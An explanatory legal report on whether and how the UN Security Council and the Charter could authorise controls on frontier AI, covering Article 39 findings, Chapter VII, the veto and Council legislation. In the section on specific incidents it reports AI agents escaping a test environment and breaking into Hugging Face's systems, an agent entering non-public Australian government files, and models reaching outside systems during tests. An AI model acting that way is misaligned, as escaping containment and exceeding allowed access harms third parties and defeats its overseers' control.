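# Legal authority for international measures to control frontier AI systems

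## What rules govern international controls on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the projects that train them. Few binding international rules deal with such systems by name. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) found that most of the previous year's governance initiatives were non-binding, and the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence binds only the states that join it. Any attempt to control a frontier project from outside therefore rests mostly on older, more general law, namely the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, other treaties and customary law. The Charter does not mention AI, so most conclusions about how it applies to chips and data centres are inferences from cases about war, weapons and sanctions.

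If a government learns that a company in another country is training an AI system the government considers dangerous, it could act alone, gather allies, or go to the UN Security Council, the body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace. What the government, its allies, or the Council may lawfully do depends on the measure they are considering.

### The range of measures

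The mildest measures require developers to report large training runs and to hold licences. A state can impose both requirements on companies in its territory through ordinary legislation, and states can commit to doing so by treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers national regulation alongside AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. These measures all rest on agreement, so the legal test is whether the state concerned has consented.

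An embargo on AI chips needs less agreement from the target than inspections do. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that the Charter does not prohibit states from imposing sanctions, alone or together, though World Trade Organization rules may limit some kinds. However, an embargo covers only the suppliers who join it. Inspections are harder to arrange because inspectors need either the target's consent or a Council decision that obliges it to admit them.

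Sabotage has to be tested against the UN Charter's ban on force. According to the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), the Charter's drafters rejected proposals to count economic pressure as "force", and lawyers generally take the word to mean armed or physical force. Measures short of force may still breach the separate rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The report acknowledges that some cyber operations may be hard to fit within the physical definition. By inference, malware that wrecks a data centre's cooling system looks more like force than malware that corrupts a training run but leaves the machines intact, though both are open to challenge.

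Air strikes count as force under any interpretation, and at least one proposal would allow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military action to destroy AI hardware among its "Protective Actions". It also provides for an appeal to the Security Council, and for an executive council that would judge whether an action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

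### The Charter's main provisions

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2(4) | Members must not threaten or use force against any state. |
| 2(7) | The UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except by enforcement measures under Chapter VII. |
| 24 | Members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. |
| 25 | Members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. |
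| 27 | Substantive decisions of the Council need nine votes and no veto. |
| 39 | The Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. |
| 40 | The Council may first call on the parties to comply with provisional measures. |
| 41 | The Council may order measures that do not involve armed force. |
| 42 | The Council may take military action if it considers Article 41 measures inadequate. |
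| 51 | States keep the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. |
| 103 | Members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. |

Some advocates of intervention have read Article 2(4) narrowly because it refers to force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". On that reading, a government that bombed a data centre could argue that it sought neither territory nor regime change. The International Law Association rejects this argument. The drafters added those words to reassure weaker states, and according to the record of the 1945 San Francisco conference, the aim was "an absolute all-inclusive prohibition".

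A state whose AI industry comes under pressure would naturally object under Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, because how a country regulates its own companies seems to be a domestic matter. But Article 2(7) exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51). To use those measures, the Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. A threat to the peace is the least demanding of these findings. The Council's debates, which Security Council Report calls "sporadic" and "politically contested", have not settled whether AI can amount to one.

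After such a finding, the Council can choose from a wide range of measures. Under Article 41, these "may include" the complete or partial interruption of economic relations and communications, and the severance of diplomatic relations, but the list is not exhaustive. A chip embargo would easily fit the text. Article 42 allows blockades and other operations by air, sea or land. The Council can use Article 42 without trying sanctions first if it considers that they would be inadequate. The drafters expected the Council to call on troops that members would supply under special agreements (Article 43). Those agreements proved too difficult to conclude, so the Council began authorising willing states to use force on its behalf instead.

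All these duties fall on states, so they fit awkwardly with a technology that companies build. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. The Charter does not mention private actors, and governments have not agreed whether the Council's demands bind such actors directly. In practice the Council works through states. In 1993, for example, it imposed an arms and petroleum embargo on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, by obliging governments to stop the supplies. A Council measure against an AI developer would most likely work the same way, through the developer's home state and its chip suppliers.

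### Voting and the veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The five states it elected in June 2026 take their seats in January 2027, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. In practice an abstention does not block a decision. For example, the Council adopted resolution 146 on the Congo in 1960 although France abstained. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them.

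A party to a dispute must abstain when the UN Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. No such duty applies to enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This may be the most important rule in the Charter for frontier AI, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

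The permanent members use the veto often enough for the threat of it to be credible. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them and the United States 94. Vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986 (Security Council Report, 2026).

Since 2022, when a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, the General Assembly must normally meet within ten working days to debate the situation concerned, but it cannot override the veto. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) describes this rule, which comes from Assembly resolution 76/262. On questions of peace and security, Articles 10 and 11 of the UN Charter give the Assembly the power to discuss and recommend, which also limits what its votes on AI can achieve. In autumn 2026 one of its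 committees adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Even if the full Assembly approved it, the resolution would not oblige any state to restrain a developer.

### Three sources of authority

Authority for intrusive measures on another state's territory can come from a UN Security Council decision, that state's consent, or the right of self-defence.

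Only a Security Council decision can impose a general duty on a state that objects. An order under Article 41 obliges every state it addresses to act, for example by stopping shipments or freezing assets, whereas an authorisation of force only permits states to act. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, resolution 83 recommended that members help to repel the attack, which, as Security Council Report explains, empowered them to fight without obliging any of them to. If the Council ordered a state to halt a training run and the state refused, the refusal would breach Article 25, but the order itself would not authorise other states to bomb the data centre.

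Consent makes many acts lawful that would otherwise be violations, including the presence of foreign troops. The International Law Association calls it "not a true exception" to the ban on force, because the ban concerns force against a state. A government can consent to a single operation or consent in advance by treaty, and the AI company's agreement is not required. Consent is fragile because a government may withdraw it or may have doubtful authority to speak for the country. In late 2006, Somalia's transitional government, which held a single city, consented to an Ethiopian intervention against the movement that controlled most of the south and centre, and the legal basis of the deployment remained uncertain. For AI, the more common problem is that a government that wants a project to succeed will not consent to having it stopped.

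A state can act in self-defence without prior authorization. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council immediately. Whether training an AI system could ever justify self-defence depends on disputed conditions, especially how imminent an attack must be.

Some governments and scholars argue that states may also use force to avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. The UN Charter contains no such right, and the International Law Association treats it as controversial.

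### Treaty, custom and peremptory norms

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates no obligation for another state unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. If a group of states agreed to cap the computation that its members may use to train an AI system, a state that did not join could lawfully ignore the cap.

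Customary international law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Unlike a treaty, it can bind states that never signed anything. A treaty rule can become custom and so bind states outside the treaty, but that takes widespread practice, which a new rule on AI would not have at the start. The ban on the use of force is both a treaty rule and a customary one.

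Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other agreements. If the Security Council ordered a chip embargo, a member that had promised in a trade agreement to supply the target would have to follow the embargo, because the Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. The trade agreement would still apply wherever it didn't conflict with the embargo.

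No treaty can set aside a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, and a treaty is void if it conflicts with one when states conclude it. The prohibition of genocide is a standard example. Lawyers also treat the ban on force as peremptory, but the International Law Association leaves open whether the peremptory rule covers every breach of Article 2(4) or only aggression, the gravest kind. A treaty clause that allowed military action against AI hardware might conflict with the broader version of the rule but not the narrower one.

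### Two errors about Chapter VII

Security Council Report examined the Council's resolutions and found that the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" is not a reliable sign that a resolution binds states or that it permits force, though diplomats and journalists often read it that way.

A Security Council resolution can bind states without citing Chapter VII. In 2006 China had strong reservations about citing Chapter VII against North Korea, so in resolution 1695 the Council instead invoked its "special responsibility" for peace. The resolution demanded that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile activities and required all states to prevent transfers of missile technology. The British representative described these measures as obligations, and no speaker denied it.

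A harder question is whether the Council can bind states without using its Chapter VII powers. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that it can. The Court reasoned that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only enforcement decisions, since Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding. France and the United Kingdom disagreed and insisted on a finding under Article 39. Naming the legal basis in a resolution also has a practical benefit, because it strengthens the legal position of national authorities who must freeze someone's assets. Still, the drafting history supports the Court's reading. A committee at San Francisco voted down an amendment that would have confined Article 25 to decisions under the Council's specific powers. Britain itself had also argued for the broad reading in a case against Albania in 1949.

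Even on the broad reading, the Council needs Chapter VII for some measures. UN sanctions and authorisations of force always draw on Chapter VII powers, whether or not the resolution cites them. A Council embargo on AI chips would therefore need at least an implicit finding under Article 39. On the Court's view, the Council might be able to impose a duty to report large training runs without such a finding.

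Citing Chapter VII does not by itself permit force. When the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, Russia and China were among the members who wanted the text to make this clear. Resolution 1718 therefore cites Chapter VII but specifies "measures under its Article 41", and adds that any additional measures would require further decisions. Parts of a Chapter VII resolution may also be non-binding. "Decides" normally signals a duty and "urges" does not, while "calls upon" can be ambiguous. A single resolution often applies different levels of pressure. According to the summary in WAM's *UN Security Council urges action against digital abuses targeting children in conflicts* (2026), resolution 2832 of October 2026, on digital technology and children in armed conflict, "demanded" that warring parties end abuses, "called on" states to consider children in digital policy and "encouraged"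 the Secretary-General to gather information.

To permit force, the Security Council now normally makes an Article 39 finding, cites Chapter VII and expressly authorises states to act, usually by "all necessary means". Older resolutions were less explicit. In April 1966 the Council called on the United Kingdom to stop tankers carrying oil for the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia, "by the use of force if necessary", without mentioning Chapter VII.

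## Can frontier AI count as a threat to the peace?

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", the Article 39 finding that most easily gives the Security Council access to its enforcement powers. The Council makes the finding itself and does not have to consult a court or scientific body first. The finding is usually a single line in a resolution's preamble, to the effect that a situation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It creates no obligations on its own, because the Council decides separately which measures, if any, should follow.

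### How much discretion the Council has

The best-known judicial account of Article 39 comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities in prison camps and the first defendant tried by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Security Council had created the tribunal in 1993 under Chapter VII, and Tadić argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. To answer him, the tribunal's Appeals Chamber had to consider whether the Council had validly invoked Chapter VII.

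In its decision of 2 October 1995, the Appeals Chamber held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39. The judges reasoned that aggression is suited to legal analysis, whereas a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". They also held that the Council is not above the law, because it belongs to an organisation founded by treaty, and that its findings must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter (Articles 1 and 2).

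The judges did not have to say where that limit lies, because there had plainly been fighting in the former Yugoslavia. They said even a purely internal war would have been enough, because the Council had repeatedly treated civil wars as threats to the peace, for example in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, and UN members generally accepted this. For AI, the tribunal's reliance on Council practice and members' acceptance matters more than the limit. On that reasoning, the concept can grow to cover a danger that nobody foresaw in 1945, if the Council treats it as a threat and UN members generally accept this. The decision does not bind the Council or other courts, and whether any court could overturn a Council finding is a separate question.

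### From wars to general dangers

The Security Council had begun to expand the concept of a threat to the peace long before the Tadić case. In 1977 it determined that South Africa's acquisition of arms was itself such a threat and imposed a mandatory arms embargo. After the Cold War it began to apply the concept to dangers that did not come from any single state.

| Text | What it said | Legal effect |
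|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement, January 1992 | The proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". | No binding duties. The members committed themselves politically to work against proliferation. |
| Resolution 1373, September 2001 | The attacks of 11 September, "like any act of international terrorism", constitute such a threat. | Binding duties on all states under Chapter VII. |
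| Resolution 2177, September 2014 | "The unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" constitutes such a threat. | No mention of Chapter VII. The Council called on states to lift travel and border restrictions and urged them to send help. |
| Climate draft, December 2021 | The Secretary-General should make climate-related security risks a central part of conflict prevention. | None, because Russia vetoed the draft. |

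The 1992 statement came from the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government. It also described economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability as a source of threats to peace and security, which is about as broad as the Council has ever been. But it was a presidential statement, not a resolution, and it did not invoke Chapter VII. Its point about proliferation had no legal consequences until 2004, when the Council repeated it in resolution 1540.

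Resolution 1373 went further in one respect, because the phrase "any act of international terrorism" covers future acts by people not yet identified. The Ebola outbreak addressed in resolution 2177 involved no attacker. The Council reasoned that the outbreak could reverse peacebuilding gains in the worst-affected countries and lead to civil unrest. Two of them, Liberia and Sierra Leone, had recently come out of civil wars, so the resolution does not establish that every epidemic is a threat to the peace. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, the Council used weaker language in resolution 2532, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That wording comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement and gives no enforcement powers.

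The climate draft, which Ireland and Niger wrote, asked for less than any of these resolutions and would have imposed no sanctions. 113 states co-sponsored it and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia objected that the draft turned a scientific and economic question into a political one, and India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where all states take part. The veto shows that one permanent member who thinks a subject belongs elsewhere can block even a mild text with wide support among UN members, though it does not establish that climate change can never threaten the peace.

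### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council has discussed AI several times without making a finding. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the first, China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Indian Express. The second meeting dealt largely with AI in war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI, and Russia warned against Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

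South Korea's president chaired an open debate on AI in the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, told the Council that scientists did not know how to design AI systems that would reliably follow instructions, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Other speakers raised disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. The range was so wide that the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, asked which AI issues were the Council's business.

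The debate took place under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", as Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. The Council uses that item for debates on many general themes, so its title does not amount to an Article 39 finding. Putting a subject on the agenda is also a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto it.

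On 31 December 2025, four Security Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI. They recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". According to the Stimson Center, the statement takes no position on AI governance, and its careful wording reflects disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it. It has less legal weight than the 1992 statement on proliferation, which all fifteen members agreed to.

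The UN Security Council did not hold a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI until 23 September 2026, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France brought the heads of three AI companies before the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Bengio, by then co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Amodei said that misuse and loss of control were grave enough to concern the Council and not only ministries of economy or technology.

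The speakers' proposals were milder than their warnings. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Amodei asked for narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States could do all of this by treaty or voluntary cooperation, without a finding under Article 39.

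Latvia convened another open debate on 24 November 2026, on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Representatives of 85 states took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and called for common baselines for frontier AI systems. India warned that the misuse of AI in armed conflicts could seriously threaten international peace and security, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). India's wording is close to that of Article 39, but it was describing misuse in war, not the training of powerful models. Six days before the debate, an informal group of Council experts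 on technology, peace and security met for the first time, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports.

The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution on AI as such by late November 2026. The closest is resolution 2832, on digital technology and children in armed conflict, which Greece drafted and the Council adopted unanimously in October. Greece's representative argued that recruiting a child through a smartphone is still recruitment, according to UA.News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children in conflicts*. The resolution therefore applies an existing subject to new tools and makes no finding about AI. Even so, members negotiated for several months over how extensively the text should address digital technology and how the UN should work with technology companies (Elbalad News, 2026).

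*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council as aware of AI but poorly equipped to deal with it. One of the five gaps it lists is that the implications of AI for Article 39 findings "remain underdeveloped". The study recommends that the Council clarify these implications using its existing machinery, because a new subsidiary body would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists.

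### Where the permanent members stand

The United States hosted the 2024 meeting, but its position has since changed. In September 2025 its delegate, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later Kratsios told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that bodies like it should share best practices instead. This objection might lose some of its force if understanding improves. President Trump's objection is more basic. He told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The US government still accepts some cooperation. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments had discussed notifying each other of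 AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News.

China supports more international cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September 2026 for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and work across borders. According to CNews, he also said that the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". This support for cooperation does not mean China would vote for a finding under Article 39, since a finding broad enough to cover American developers would also cover Chinese ones.

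Russia doubts that the Council is the right place to deal with AI. According to the Stimson Center, in 2025 it maintained its long-standing view that the Council's work on AI would duplicate work elsewhere, such as the talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 its representative said that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. At the November debate, Russia's ambassador said the UN Charter and international law were as relevant as ever despite technological change, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. Russia therefore accepts that the Charter applies to new technology but does not want the Council to manage AI, a position close to the one it took on climate change in 2021.

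France and the United Kingdom are more favourable. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at the September meeting the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework. On 30 October Barrot wrote that the risks of the latest models had become a real challenge to international peace and security, according to Elbalad News. The usual formula uses the word "threat" instead of "challenge".

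### Three possible findings

#### AI development as such

The Council could find that the development of frontier AI threatens the peace wherever it happens. Article 39 would allow this because it covers "any" threat, and the Council's findings on proliferation and terrorism show that it can treat a general danger as a threat without naming a country. Supporters could cite Bengio's argument that no state can contain the risk alone.

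The precedents fit frontier AI imperfectly. When the Council called proliferation and terrorism threats to the peace, treaties already restricted nuclear and biological weapons, and terrorist attacks were already crimes. Training a large AI model is generally lawful, and most governments want the benefits. In the 2025 debate, France and the United Kingdom praised AI as a tool for early warning and data analysis in peacekeeping. Delangue told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against an attack by AI agents. A finding that the whole technology is a threat would cover such defensive uses too, and it could pass only if the United States and China voted against the interests of their own industries or abstained.

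The Council could more easily defend a narrower finding that terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons threatens the peace, since this hardly goes beyond what it has already said about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Amodei proposed an agreement on roughly this subject, and India raised the misuse of AI by terrorists. But such a finding would support controls on dangerous biological uses much better than it would support a general cap on training. A finding about the loss of human control would cover frontier training itself, but it would lack the legal background that the older findings had.

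#### One state's project

The Council has most often made findings about particular countries, and some of these concerned what a government was building or acquiring. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, for example, the Council found "a clear threat to international peace and security" and imposed sanctions. Its 1977 finding on South Africa is in one way closer to AI, because it concerned ordinary arms that other states could lawfully own. The Council treated South Africa's acquisition of these arms as a threat because of the government's conduct, including apartheid and attacks on neighbouring states.

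By inference, the Council could find that a frontier project in one country threatens the peace but similar projects elsewhere do not. It would need a reason to single that country out, such as evidence that the government planned to use the system for attacks or had ignored serious failures of control. North Korea had defied an earlier Council demand, but the Council has made no comparable demand about AI.

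The Security Council could treat a state's refusal to do what it has asked as a threat to the peace. In January 1992 it urged Libya to cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners, including the one that came down on Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya did not, and in resolution 748 the Council found that its failure to respond, and to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, was a threat to the peace. The Council could similarly ask a government to disclose or suspend a training run, then treat a refusal as the threat. This is the easiest of the three findings to fit into existing practice. Because the United States and China can veto it, it would mainly be available against states that matter less for frontier AI.

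#### A specific incident

Two incidents in 2026 allow a more concrete test. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website and accessed public and non-public files, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on the day of the Council's September meeting. OpenAI told the Australian government only months after the incident, in a message to a general e-mail address, according to *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc.

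The Hugging Face intrusion was technically serious, but the victim was a company, and nobody has attributed the attack to a government. The Australian case is more clearly international, because a system built by a company in one country entered the government files of another. In both cases the reported harm was unauthorised access, not deaths or physical destruction, and was far less severe than the harm from the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Ebola outbreak. The incidents fit better under Articles 34 and 35 of the Charter, which let any member bring to the Council a situation that might lead to international friction, and let the Council investigate it. Australia could use that route without anyone claiming that the peace was already under threat.

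Still, an Article 39 finding concerns future danger, and a minor incident can be evidence of a larger one. Days before the September meeting, a UN scientific panel concluded that the Hugging Face incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably keep such systems under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during tests. The Council could cite this pattern, and the wide discretion recognised in the Tadić decision would probably cover a finding on that basis. The case would be weak on the known facts, but much stronger if agents disabled a hospital network or a power grid in another country and their developer could not stop them.

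The NYU study points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be traced to them, which may be missing when autonomous agents are involved. This is less of an obstacle to finding a threat to the peace, because the Ebola resolution identified no wrongdoer. It becomes a real problem when the Council then has to decide which states must act and what they must do.

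### Does the concept have any limit?

If disease, terrorism and now perhaps software can count as threats to the peace, critics can fairly ask whether anything is excluded. If a threat is whatever the Council calls a threat, requiring a finding under Article 39 does not limit the Council's power. John Foster Dulles, who helped negotiate the Charter for the United States and later became secretary of state, described the Council in 1950 as "a law unto itself". The concern is stronger for AI because much of the danger lies in the future and experts disagree about it. The Council could act against a country that has broken no rule, based on a forecast that nobody can check.

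Under the Tadić decision, the Council's findings must respect the Charter's Purposes and Principles. That would rule out some abuses, such as declaring a country's AI industry a threat merely to protect its competitors' market share, which serves none of the Charter's purposes. But this limit is partly circular, because the first purpose in Article 1 is to prevent and remove threats to the peace, and the Council decides what those are.

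A better reply draws on the other half of the tribunal's reasoning, which relied on what UN members generally accept. The Council's broad findings mostly concerned dangers that nearly all governments already recognised. More than 130 states co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, and the Council adopted it unanimously. The Council also explained how the outbreak could lead to disorder. A finding on AI could meet the same standard if it identified a specific danger, gave evidence for it and explained how the danger could lead to conflict or serious harm across borders. The Charter does not expressly require the Council to give such reasons, so this standard is more a way to judge a finding than a rule that would void a badly reasoned one.

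## Can the Security Council order every state to regulate AI developers?

Most UN Security Council resolutions deal with a particular conflict or country. A few impose general duties on all states without naming a target, and lawyers call these Council legislation. The main examples are resolution 1373 (2001), on terrorism, and resolution 1540 (2004), on weapons of mass destruction. In both, the Council told governments what their national laws must prohibit. If the Council found that frontier AI threatened the peace, it could adopt a similar resolution ordering every government to regulate the developers in its territory.

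### Resolution 1373

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

Paragraph 1 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires every state to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts, and to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt them. Each state must also forbid its nationals, and anyone else in its territory, to make funds or financial services available to such people. Paragraph 2 requires states to deny terrorists safe haven, treat terrorist acts as serious crimes in domestic law, help with one another's criminal investigations, and control their borders and travel documents.

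Paragraph 3 is weaker because it only "calls upon" states to exchange information and to join the existing treaties, including a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. A state could stay out of the convention, but it still had to criminalise terrorist financing under paragraph 1. The Council's fifteen members had voted to impose the kind of duty that states normally accept by treaty.

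Paragraph 6 created a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor implementation and called on states to report to it within 90 days. The duties have no expiry date. The text does not define terrorism, so governments had considerable freedom to decide which acts their new laws would cover.

### Resolution 1540

In September 2003 US President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The US government took nearly three months to draft a text and three more to win over the other permanent members, according to Arms Control Today, a magazine on weapons policy. Persuading the rest of the Council took another month. The sponsors argued that existing treaties bound states but did little to keep such weapons from terrorists and smugglers. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the Council stated that proliferation was a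 threat to the peace, which allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII.

The main duties are in the first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*:

- Under paragraph 1, states must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
- Under paragraph 2, states must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.
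- Under paragraph 3, states must control the weapons and related materials in their territory. That includes keeping account of them, protecting them physically, policing the border and controlling exports, with checks on the final user and penalties for violations.

The Council left the details to national governments, requiring "appropriate effective" laws and measures without saying what would be enough. A spokesman for the US mission admitted in March 2004 that nobody had yet developed standards for judging compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*. The vague wording made the text easier for governments to accept, but it also lets states with very different controls claim to comply.

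Paragraph 4 created another committee of the whole Council, which examines states' reports and then reports to the Council. France told members that the committee would decide by unanimity, and the resolution does not let it inspect sites or punish governments. Reporting is not compulsory either. The resolution only "calls upon" states to report, although Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes all members as "obliged" to do so. Pakistan promised to report on time but said it would not accept any demand for access to its nuclear facilities.

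The sponsors first wanted the committee to last no more than six months. The final text gave it two years, and in 2006 the Council extended it for two more. After further extensions, its mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. New Zealand had called the draft a stopgap, and Pakistan said after the vote that it hoped new treaties would soon relieve the Council of the task. Supporters can cite the extensions as evidence that governments have come to accept the system, while critics can cite them as an example of an emergency measure replacing the treaty that was supposed to follow it.

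### The dispute over interdiction

An early draft of resolution 1540 used the word "interdiction", which means stopping ships, aircraft or vehicles to search for and seize illegal cargo. In 2003 the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Arms Control Today reports that China objected to the word because it doubted that intercepting ships on suspicion was legal. The United States removed it, and China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on the draft, that the sponsors had done so at his delegation's request.

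Paragraph 10 of the final text "calls upon" states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, in accordance with their national law and consistent with international law. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, insisted that nothing in the resolution prevented the initiative from continuing "under existing international law", according to a transcript published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. This result could satisfy both governments, because the United States kept whatever rights of interception it already had and China made sure that the resolution added none. This suggests that an AI resolution with the same wording would not give any navy a new right to board a foreign ship carrying AI chips.

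States also disagreed about whether the draft authorised enforcement against governments that failed to comply. In March 2004 a US official confirmed to Arms Control Today that such governments might face threats of sanctions or military force. In the debate on the draft, the United Kingdom said that it authorised no enforcement action and that any such action "would require a new Council decision". Pakistan's representative later pointed to a line in the preamble about the need to combat terrorist threats "by all means" and said that states had reason to fear a hidden authorisation of force. Germany repeated the United Kingdom's point after the vote.

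These assurances matter because the final text does not expressly prohibit enforcement by individual states. Security Council Report notes that the International Court of Justice considers the discussions leading to a resolution when it interprets the text. Several sponsors are on record rejecting the claim that resolution 1540 implicitly permits force, which makes that claim very weak.

### Does the Charter allow Council legislation?

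The legal argument for Council legislation is that the wording of the UN Charter allows the Council to order every state to pass a law. Article 39 covers general dangers as well as threats from one country, and the list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended. Article 25 requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 48 allows the Council to require action from all of them or only some.

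Several governments accepted this reasoning openly in 2004. Spain, one of the sponsors, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and was competent to do so. Angola used the word "legislation" for resolution 1373 as well. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiations could take years and that terrorists would use the time.

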